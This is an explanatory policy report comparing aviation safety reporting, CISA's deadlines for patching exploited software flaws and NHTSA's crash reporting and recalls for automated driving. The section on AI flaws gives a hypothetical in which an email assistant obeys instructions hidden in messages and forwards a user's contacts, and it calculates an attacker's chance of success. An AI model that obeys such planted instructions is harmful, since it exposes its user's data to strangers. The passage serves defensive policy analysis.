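An airline that ignores a repair order from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't legally fly the aircraft, whereas a driver can ignore a recall notice and keep using the car. In the United States, the FAA makes the rules, orders repairs and runs air traffic control, while NASA collects confidential reports and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes. People who hold up aviation as a model, as hospital reformers did, often treat the reporting of near misses and the power to order repairs as one system.

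### Who collects, who investigates and who gives orders

A plane crash led to the creation of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

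The FAA pays for the ASRS, but NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots are reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. Suppose a pilot misreads an instrument and climbs 1,000 feet too high. If the pilot reports this to NASA within 10 days, the FAA may still record a violation, but it will generally not impose a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found to have broken its rules in the previous five years. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding a report to the public database. They also pass on warnings about urgent hazards, but can't require anyone to act on them.

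The NTSB cannot give orders either. It is independent of the FAA and can criticise it in public, but according to its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, it "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment."

The FAA's main tool for repairs is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or modify every aircraft, engine or part of a particular design by a deadline. Airlines must record their compliance for each aircraft, and FAA inspectors can check these records. The FAA normally publishes a proposal and invites comments before it issues a directive, but it can skip this step in an emergency.

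### A broken fan blade

On 27 August 2016, a fan blade broke off in an engine of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737. Debris punctured the cabin, which lost pressure, but the pilots landed safely in Florida and nobody was hurt. The blade had broken at a fatigue crack, which grows a little with each flight. Ultrasound can find these cracks before the blade fails, and on 25 August 2017 the FAA proposed a directive requiring airlines to inspect certain blades with it.

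The FAA had not issued the final directive by 17 April 2018, when a blade broke on another Southwest 737. This time debris broke a window and a passenger died. On 20 April the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave airlines 20 days to inspect the blades in the most heavily used engines.

The FAA therefore did not issue a binding order until almost 20 months after the first failure and three days after the death. It had the power to order a repair but was slow to use it. Once it did, the order applied to every airline under its authority.

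### What happens to the NTSB's recommendations

The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, must reply in writing to every NTSB recommendation within 90 days. According to OpenJurist's *49 USC 1135*, the reply must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for whatever it adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires regular written updates on those that remain open.

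The NTSB decides when to close a recommendation, and closing one "usually takes several years", according to its *Safety Recommendations*. It has issued 15,682 recommendations across all forms of transport since 1967 and closed 82% of them as "acceptable", according to its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. On 30 September 2025, it had 300 aviation recommendations open.

The FAA's record since 2000 looks less impressive. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, analysed the 1,396 recommendations the NTSB sent the FAA over about 25 years. Nearly a quarter ended with action the NTSB considered unacceptable or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. Of the 187 still open, about a third had an unacceptable response and 15 were more than ten years old.

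One of the open recommendations is for the FAA to require flight data recorders, and monitoring of the data, on charter flights and similar services. The NTSB made it in 2016 and has repeated it five times. At least 19 people have died in the accidents that led it to do so, although a recorder might not have saved them.

Some of the FAA's refusals may be sensible. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the agency, told Featherston and colleagues that the FAA must analyse the costs and benefits of a new rule, whereas the NTSB can recommend whatever it likes. The 82% "acceptable" figure reflects the NTSB's judgement of what recipients did, not the share of hazards removed. Still, an outside body decides whether the response is good enough.

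### The collision near National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

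The helicopter was flying down the Potomac River on Route 4, a path on the FAA's helicopter charts with a ceiling of 200 feet near the airport. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and its approach crossed the route. The NTSB's chair told Congress that, according to the agency's final report, a jet on the normal descent to runway 33 would pass only about 75 feet above a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the river's eastern shore (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

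Even that gap was unreliable. The Black Hawk's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, which was within the equipment's permitted errors. Of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 went above the height limit at some point.

Controllers relied mainly on helicopter pilots to watch for airliners and keep clear of them. The Black Hawk's instructor twice said he had the jet in sight, but he was probably looking at a different plane. Radio interference kept the crew from hearing an instruction to pass behind the jet. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were on duty to split the job.

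### Years of close encounters

Homendy sets out how often helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport, according to several separate sets of records:

| Records | Period | Close encounters | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline safety programmes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports | The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, reviewed reports from its own pilots |
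| FAA system that automatically flags risky events | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 a month within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Staff reviewed individual alerts, mainly for breaches of the rules |
| FAA radar-based records for Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 within 1,000 feet, including 348 within 500 feet | The FAA had not used them to track close encounters |

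Not all of the roughly 15,200 encounters, about 390 a month, were near misses. A helicopter almost a mile from a jet may be safe if its pilot is watching the jet. The 348 encounters within 500 feet are harder to dismiss. Pilots reported relatively few events, partly because they can't report aircraft they never noticed.

In July 2015 the ASRS also received a report of a near miss between a helicopter and a plane circling to land on runway 33, the same manoeuvre that the American Airlines jet was making ten years later.

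The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of these records. Its automated system generated 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They were largely checking for rule violations, and a very close pass could be legal because the rules set no minimum distance when a pilot takes responsibility for keeping clear by sight. The reviewers also did not normally look for voluntary reports of the same events.

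Other organisations knew less. PSA could not see the FAA's data on how close aircraft had come to each other. The Army did not ask the FAA for data, did not monitor its own helicopters' flight data and received hardly any reports from its pilots. In the year before the collision, pilots in the brigade that operated the Black Hawk filed no hazard reports on any subject.

Helicopter crews often did not know they had come too close to another aircraft. An airliner's collision-avoidance system may issue an instruction to climb or descend, but the crew of a helicopter without the system gets no alarm. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off these alarms, which suggests that just telling operators about them could have prevented some encounters.

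### Why the route stayed where it was

Controllers at the airport had identified the danger years earlier. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the site of the later accident. A working group of tower controllers then proposed moving or removing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport, and it made further proposals over the following years. Members told investigators that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt the proposals.

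The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement". Its rules required it to review the chart every year, but it could not show the NTSB a record of any review.

Moving helicopters away from the river would have caused problems, because police and other emergency helicopters needed a way through the area. Always keeping the standard distance between helicopters and airliners would probably have forced controllers to hold helicopters back and send some jets around to try landing again. These were good reasons to look for an alternative route, but they don't explain why the controllers received no answer.

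The 90-day deadline applies to recommendations from the NTSB, which normally makes them after an accident. Controllers who saw the same hazard beforehand had no comparable right to a decision.

The FAA's role was also different in the two cases. With the fan blades, it could order airlines to inspect another company's product. At Washington, it was responsible for noticing that a helicopter route was unsafe when it had charted the route and directed the traffic on it. The oversight office it had set up for air traffic control in 2004 was part of the FAA itself. The NTSB was independent but could not order the FAA to move the route.

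Fear may have discouraged some warnings, even though staff had a confidential reporting programme. Controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable using it, and they and their colleagues filed 520 reports related to the airport between 2011 and August 2023. But other FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to them until after retiring.

### What changed after the collision

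The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the accident. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to close the dangerous stretch of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. On 14 March the FAA went further than the NTSB asked and removed that stretch from its charts. The change came 44 days after the collision and almost 12 years after the near miss that had prompted the controllers' first proposal.

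The NTSB concluded in January 2026 that the FAA had failed to analyse the available data properly or act on warnings from local controllers. It made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The recommendations include creating a public database of close encounters, with a standard definition of "close", and having the FAA tell operators promptly when their aircraft have been involved in one.

Progress since then has been mixed. In July 2026 Homendy complained that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). That seems a little harsh, since the FAA had removed the route and temporarily changed the number of arrivals allowed. But in September the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* reports. The FAA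 has promised an update on all the recommendations by 31 May 2027, according to The Air Current.

The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft. In an NTSB simulation, a version with spoken alerts warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and told them where to look. The real crew got an alert about 20 seconds before the collision, and it did not include the helicopter's position.

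In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA told the NTSB that it would not pursue further ADS-B requirements. That exchange concerned charter and tour flights and followed a 2019 collision between two sightseeing planes in Alaska, so a different answer would not have put the equipment in the American Airlines jet. After the Washington collision, an FAA official said at the NTSB's hearing that the agency supported a wider requirement, but by September 2026 the agency had not said whether it would write one.

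Congress may settle the matter. On 7 December 2026, leaders of both parties announced a compromise bill to require ADS-B In on civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The deadline would be 2031, according to *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash* (Blair, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the compromise.

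### How much credit does reporting deserve?

Airline travel became much safer in the decades after NASA started the ASRS, but so much else changed that the timing proves little. The fatal 1974 crash near Dulles also led the FAA to require airliners to carry an instrument that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. After a fatal midair collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry collision-avoidance systems. Both systems warn pilots automatically, whether or not anyone files a report.

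Aviation also has several advantages that make reports more useful than they would be elsewhere:

- Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, so a single directive can deal with a fault in thousands of similar aircraft.
- The FAA must certify a design before airlines can use it. It therefore has engineering records to consult when something fails, and it can withdraw its approval.
- Pilots and controllers are trained professionals who know what a normal flight looks like, and recorders can often confirm their accounts.
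- Pilots are on board. A fault that they fail to report could kill them on a later flight.

Reporting probably helps, since these advantages are of little use against a hazard that nobody has noticed. The Washington case partly supports this: people who worked there identified the dangerous location more than a decade before the crash. But the route stayed open, even though they had training, confidential channels and a strong interest in preventing a crash. Better reporting would have helped the Army, which had almost no reporting. The FAA mainly needed someone responsible for deciding what to do about the reports it already had.

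The comparison with AI is weaker still. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, looks to aviation safety reporting for lessons on overseeing AI systems in use. Some of aviation's advantages carry over, since a few companies make the most capable models and can update those they run on their own servers. But they can't update copies that people have downloaded, and Ansari notes that further training by someone else can remove a model's safeguards. Most users have no training in recognising a failure, especially when the wrong answer sounds plausible. The developers' engineers are better able to recognise one, but unlike pilots, they are seldom the people it would harm.

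## Software vulnerabilities: a list with repair deadlines

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the US government's civilian networks, publishes a list of software flaws that attackers have used, and federal agencies must repair each one by a deadline. In contrast, the controllers at Washington could warn the FAA about the helicopter route, but it never had to answer them by a particular date.

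### A catalogue that obliges nobody to repair anything

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for example to read private files or take over a computer. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2022-41080. A flaw keeps the same identifier however many attacks use it, so a software company, a researcher and a hospital can all be sure they are discussing the same flaw. NHTSA had no such identifier to connect the complaints it received about GM's ignition switch.

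*KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* puts the number of known software vulnerabilities at about 250,000, with more than 25,000 new ones in 2022. Adding a flaw to the CVE catalogue doesn't oblige anyone to repair it, and CISA's *BOD 22-01* states that even federal agencies do not have to install updates for every CVE. Requiring them to do so would waste a lot of work, because attackers have exploited fewer than 4% of CVEs. The standard severity score is a poor guide to which ones, because it leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and attackers often combine several less severe flaws to break in.

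Publishing flaws sooner hasn't led to prompt repairs. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of the most severe flaws, found that the average time between reserving an identifier and publishing the details had fallen to about 33 days by 2024. The median repair took 1,668 days, or more than four and a half years. Other researchers measure much shorter repair times, so the exact figure is doubtful, but they also find that many published flaws stay open for months or years.

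### Three conditions and a due date

In November 2021 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list. CISA adds a flaw when it meets three conditions:

- The flaw has a CVE identifier.
- There is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it. A demonstration in a laboratory is not enough.
- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the software's maker.

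Each entry has a due date. Under the directive, agencies normally had two weeks to fix a flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021, and CISA could shorten these deadlines in an emergency. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) reports that in practice, from spring 2022 onwards, CISA gave three weeks for most flaws.

The directive was mandatory for civilian agencies of the executive branch and covered systems that contractors ran for them. It exempted national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. Companies, hospitals and city governments could choose whether to use the list.

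CISA gave no waivers. An agency that could not install an update in time had to take the machine off its network, even if the manufacturer no longer supported it. However, SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline. The pressure to meet deadlines came from others seeing when an agency was late. Agencies reported their progress through a federal dashboard, and CISA sent an annual status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director.

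CISA can check repairs much more easily than the FDA or NHTSA can. Scanning software can examine thousands of computers and count those that still have the flaw, whereas NHTSA relied on carmakers' reports of how many cars they had repaired. A scan typically shows only that someone has installed the update, which may be faulty, but this is still closer to a closure test than the checks on device and vehicle recalls are.

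### From disclosure to deadline: a flaw in Microsoft Exchange

CVE-2022-41080 is a critical flaw in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software.

- 8 November 2022: Microsoft disclosed the flaw and released an update that fixed it.
- 10 January 2023: CISA added the flaw to its list.
- 31 January 2023: Federal agencies reached their deadline.
- During 2023: Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses, found the flaw at about 6% of the organisations it examined. Edwards, a Bitsight researcher, estimates that organisations fixed it by the deadline only about 9% of the time.

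The update had been available for 12 weeks by the deadline, so Microsoft did not cause the delay. Most of the organisations in Bitsight's data were not required to meet the deadline. The organisations did better with BlueKeep, an older Windows flaw, fixing it on time in more than 60% of cases, but the default deadline for a flaw that old was six months.

The gap between disclosure and listing can be much shorter. On 24 April 2024, researchers at the network equipment maker Cisco described an espionage campaign that used a flaw in the company's products. CISA listed the flaw the same day and gave agencies a week to repair it, according to the security company Tenable. Tenable found that education, energy and transport organisations took the longest to repair the flaw.

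### Do deadlines speed repair?

The evidence comes mainly from CISA and Bitsight. CISA reported in 2023 that federal agencies had dealt with more than 12 million findings since the directive began, counting each flaw on each machine separately. According to a CISA figure reported by The Record, agencies' exposure to attack through listed flaws on internet-facing systems fell by 79% between fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Neither figure shows what agencies would have done without deadlines, so comparisons are more useful. Edwards analysed scans of 1.4 million organisations for 7,772 flaws, of which 195 were on the list.

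| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | Average repair time for listed and unlisted flaws | 9 days shorter for listed flaws, or 36 days on internet-facing systems |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Change in the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more | Down 72% at federal agencies and 31% at other bodies that used CISA's scanning service |
| Edwards | Median repair time for listed and unlisted flaws | 174 days and 621 days |
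| Edwards | Critical flaws with a one-week deadline that organisations fixed on time | 53.6% at federal agencies and 34.2% elsewhere |

The gap between 174 and 621 days is weak evidence that deadlines work. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in Bitsight's sample were critical, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones, and organisations hurry to fix critical flaws anyway. When Edwards compared flaws of equal severity, organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times faster. Listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

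Listed flaws also get more publicity, especially those used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Every listed flaw has a remedy, while some unlisted ones may not. Nearly all of the 1.4 million organisations were free to ignore the due dates, so a legal duty can't explain most of the gap. At most, the gap shows that organisations respond to being told which flaws attackers are using.

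Comparing organisations bound by the directive with those that are not is a better test, because both groups face the same flaws with the same publicity. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than unbound organisations to meet a deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Some of this gap may have other causes. For example, larger organisations repair flaws faster, and agencies also have the dashboard and CISA's scans to help them. The directive as a whole probably sped up repairs, but it is hard to separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the monitoring that came with them. Even with both, agencies missed the one-week deadline for nearly half of the critical flaws.

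Organisations fully repaired 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's annual report on data breaches (cited in Sistany, 2026, *After Cheap Discovery*). The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for the analysis (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* says that its data cover 10,000 organisations, few of which can be federal agencies.

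These organisations still closed the findings they got to in a median of nine days, but the number of findings involving listed flaws rose by 78%. Like the hospitals that collect more incident reports than they can investigate, they had more known problems than their staff could handle. AI is likely to increase the number of known flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

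### Three days for some flaws, no date for others

CISA replaced the 2021 directive on 10 June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) keeps the list but no longer relies on it alone. The time allowed now depends on four questions:

- Can people reach the machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw on the list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

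Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. They have up to 60 days for others, and the least urgent can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. In the most serious cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker has already broken in, since an update doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed.

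Garrity explains that the new deadlines become binding 180 days after the directive, which is 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires cloud companies to adopt matching rules by the same day. CISA was already setting very short deadlines before then. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on an order covering PHP, a programming language that many websites use, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

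Sistany thinks CISA is right to set priorities, because agencies would ignore an order to fix everything promptly. But some known flaws in government systems now have no repair date. A deep flaw in an internal system could go unfixed for years until the system is upgraded, and such flaws may be the hardest to fix and the most useful to an intruder.

### Who has no deadline

Neither directive requires anything of the company that wrote the faulty software. A carmaker has to offer a free repair for a safety defect, but a software company can leave its customers to find and install the update. CISA can only urge the company to hurry. Goldstein and colleagues, who worked at CISA, called the agency's list "a clear example of the security burden falling on the customer".

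Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to give an early warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, it will also require them to repair flaws. Sistany points out that a company that finds a flaw itself and postpones the repair doesn't have to report it under the Act until someone exploits it.

Requiring companies to report the flaws they find could backfire, because a company could avoid reporting by not looking. CISA has partly solved this problem for agencies. Under the new directive, the deadline can start when an agency detects a flaw, even if CISA has not listed it. The dashboard receives scan results automatically, so CISA would notice if an agency stopped scanning. No regulator can monitor software companies in a comparable way.

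Under the 2021 directive, the repair period began only after an attack somewhere, which is often too late for the first victims. According to CISA, attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. Qualys estimates that the first attack comes, on average, seven days before a patch exists, but such estimates are sensitive to errors in the exploitation dates. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) found that 40% of the dates in its first set were actually dates when someone had published attack code. Removing doubtful cases left 59 flaws for which evidence of exploitation preceded evidence of a patch, by a median of 7.6 days.

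CISA also lists a flaw only if agencies can do something about it. This is reasonable, since agencies can't install a patch that doesn't exist. But a flaw may stay off the list if its maker never produces a patch, unless CISA can recommend another remedy. In these cases CISA contacts the maker, and warns the public by other means if no patch is coming.

### How far AI flaws fit

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software flaws. If a bug in a chatbot's website lets strangers read users' conversations, the developer can fix the code and confirm that the bug is gone. CISA's approach suits these cases well, which may help explain the proposal to begin government AI reporting with security incidents.

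A model's behaviour is harder to repair. Suppose an AI assistant that manages email sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a message, such as an order to forward the user's contacts to a stranger. In tests, it obeys 30 of 1,000 malicious messages. The behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the developer set through training, so there is no faulty line of code to replace. After further training, the model still obeys 3 in 1,000.

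This is a fix in that it lowers the failure rate, which protects a user who receives the occasional malicious email. It does little to stop a determined attacker. If each attempt has an independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who sends 1,000 messages has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997^1,000).

A deadline for this flaw would therefore need an agreed test and a maximum failure rate. Checking the version number would not be enough, since the new version still fails sometimes. The trigger would also need to be broader than evidence of exploitation, because many AI failures hurt people without any attacker, as when a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose.

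A repair deadline could bind the developer if it runs the model on its own servers, but for a downloaded model the deadline would have to bind the users, as with Exchange.

CISA's rule for machines that cannot be updated applies better to AI. An agency has to disconnect those machines, and a developer could likewise stop the assistant from forwarding email until it passes the test. Users would lose a convenient feature, but the developer could meet the deadline before knowing how to repair the model.

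## Automated driving: crash reports backed by recall power

NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, can order repairs to the software that drives a car, whereas CISA can only urge a software company to repair its product. US law treats driving software as motor vehicle equipment, so NHTSA's recall power applies to it as it does to ignition switches. Since 2021, companies have also had to report crashes that involve this software. Few other AI products are subject to both mandatory reporting and a regulator that can compel repairs.

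### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order to 108 companies in June 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. Before then, the agency had limited sources of prompt crash reports, and these varied by company, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

The order covers two kinds of system. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and brake, but a human has to watch the road the whole time. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least under certain conditions. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the software handed control back to the driver a second before the crash.

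The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several of the requirements in NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021):

| Crash | Rule in 2021 | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within 1 day, update after 10 days | Report within 5 days |
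| Vehicle towed away, automated driving | Report within 1 day, update after 10 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, driver assistance, none of the harms in the first row | Report within 1 day, update after 10 days | No report |
| Other property damage, automated driving | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car crashed alone or hit something |
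| Other property damage, driver assistance | No report | No report |

The duty to report begins when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA's chief counsel said the 2025 changes would let developers "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Consumer Reports objects in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that they drop some useful reports and do little about underreporting. The five-day reporting deadline is still short compared with the 30 days device manufacturers get, so the missing tow-away reports are probably the greater loss.

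The current order runs until April 2028. In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for three years, according to Truck Driver News' *Automated Vehicles Face New Crash Reporting Review*.

### Tesla's Autopilot and parked fire engines

On 22 January 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a fire engine parked at a crash scene on a freeway in Culver City, California. It was the first of 11 crashes that NHTSA cited when it opened an investigation in August 2021. In each, a Tesla using Autopilot or its cruise control had hit a vehicle at a scene where emergency crews were working. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes with flashing lights, flares or cones.

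Autopilot relied on the driver to notice such hazards, and it checked whether the driver was paying attention mainly by sensing hands on the steering wheel. In September 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers find better ways to check. The NTSB can't compel carmakers to follow its recommendations, and in February 2020 it complained that Tesla had not replied.

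In September 2021, Tesla sent its cars a software update that helped them detect emergency lights at night. NHTSA wrote the next month to ask why the company had not filed a recall. A manufacturer that repairs a safety defect must file a recall even if the repair is a software update. The filing puts the defect and the remedy on the public record, and NHTSA can then check whether the remedy worked.

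The December 2023 recall covered about 2 million cars, nearly every Tesla on US roads. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to send out an update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough detail to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

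NHTSA immediately opened a second inquiry to determine whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and the agency's early tests of them had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. In May 2024 the agency told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars. We can't tell from this number whether the crash rate had fallen, because we don't know how many miles those cars were driven. But even if the rate had fallen, a safeguard that an inattentive driver can switch off is questionable.

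The recall came almost six years after the Culver City crash, and officials raised doubts about it less than five months later. The second inquiry was still open in October 2025, after 18 months, although NHTSA's target is 120 days.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. When Waymo's cars illegally passed such buses, the company found and fixed one cause much faster than Tesla acted on Autopilot, but the cars kept passing them. The dates up to the recall come mainly from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

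- 20 August 2025: Waymo released new driving software, which reached most of its cars in mid-September.
- 22 September: A Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the fault. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus while children were getting off, and a local television station broadcast the video.
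- 17 October: NHTSA opened an investigation.
- 30 October: Waymo decided to send out an urgent update instead of waiting for its next regular release.
- 5–17 November: Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars.
- 24 November: NHTSA asked whether Waymo would stop operating at the times when children travel to and from school. The Austin school district said the company had refused, according to *Waymo school buses probe*.
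- 1 December: Another Waymo car passed a bus that was loading children, the district said.
- 10 December: Waymo filed the recall.
- Mid-January 2026: Austin's count of illegal passes reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.
- 25 March: A Waymo car passed another Austin bus. The NTSB, which had been investigating since January, added the case to its inquiry, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).
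- 6 November: NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

Every affected car had the update eight weeks after the first known case. The repair took 12 days and, unlike an ordinary recall, didn't require owners to visit a garage. But two weeks later another violation occurred, and NHTSA took almost a year to open its inquiry into the repair.

The crash reporting order did not uncover the problem, because passing a stopped school bus without hitting anything is not a crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the investigation, lists one media report, no complaints from the public and no reports from the manufacturer. NHTSA inferred that there had probably been other cases because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

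Austin's school police had not known either. Bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars to them, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. After the Atlanta case became news, the police found the violations by reviewing video from cameras on the buses. This active surveillance worked because the district had already installed the cameras to catch human drivers.

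A crash gets much faster attention. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on the fifth day (NHTSA, 2026). The agency opened an investigation within about a week.

### One kind of violation, several causes

Waymo programs its cars to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way. The update prioritized staying stopped for the bus over clearing the way.

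That repair may well have fixed the fault it addressed, but cars can pass a school bus for other reasons. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Changing the priorities in the driving software could not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

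In the Atlanta case, Waymo said its car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations, the first in May 2025, three months before the software release that Waymo blamed. The recall therefore seems to have removed one of several failure modes that produce the same violation.

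NHTSA says most of the violations it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. This doesn't prove the update failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period since includes most of a school year. Suppose there were 20 violations in those two months and 30 in the next six. Most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have halved, from 10 to 5.

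The better measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded the number of encounters for each car. The public can't calculate this rate, because the agency treats even the total number of violations as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

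Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but incomplete evidence, since the first violation in Waymo's own recall report did not lead to one. The inquiry could still lead to a wider recall. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB may take 12 to 24 months to publish its final report.

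### Keeping the cars off the freeway

Waymo has also had to repeat a recall over cars driving on stretches of freeway closed for roadworks. In spring 2026 it restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June, according to the June recall report published by NHTSA (2026).

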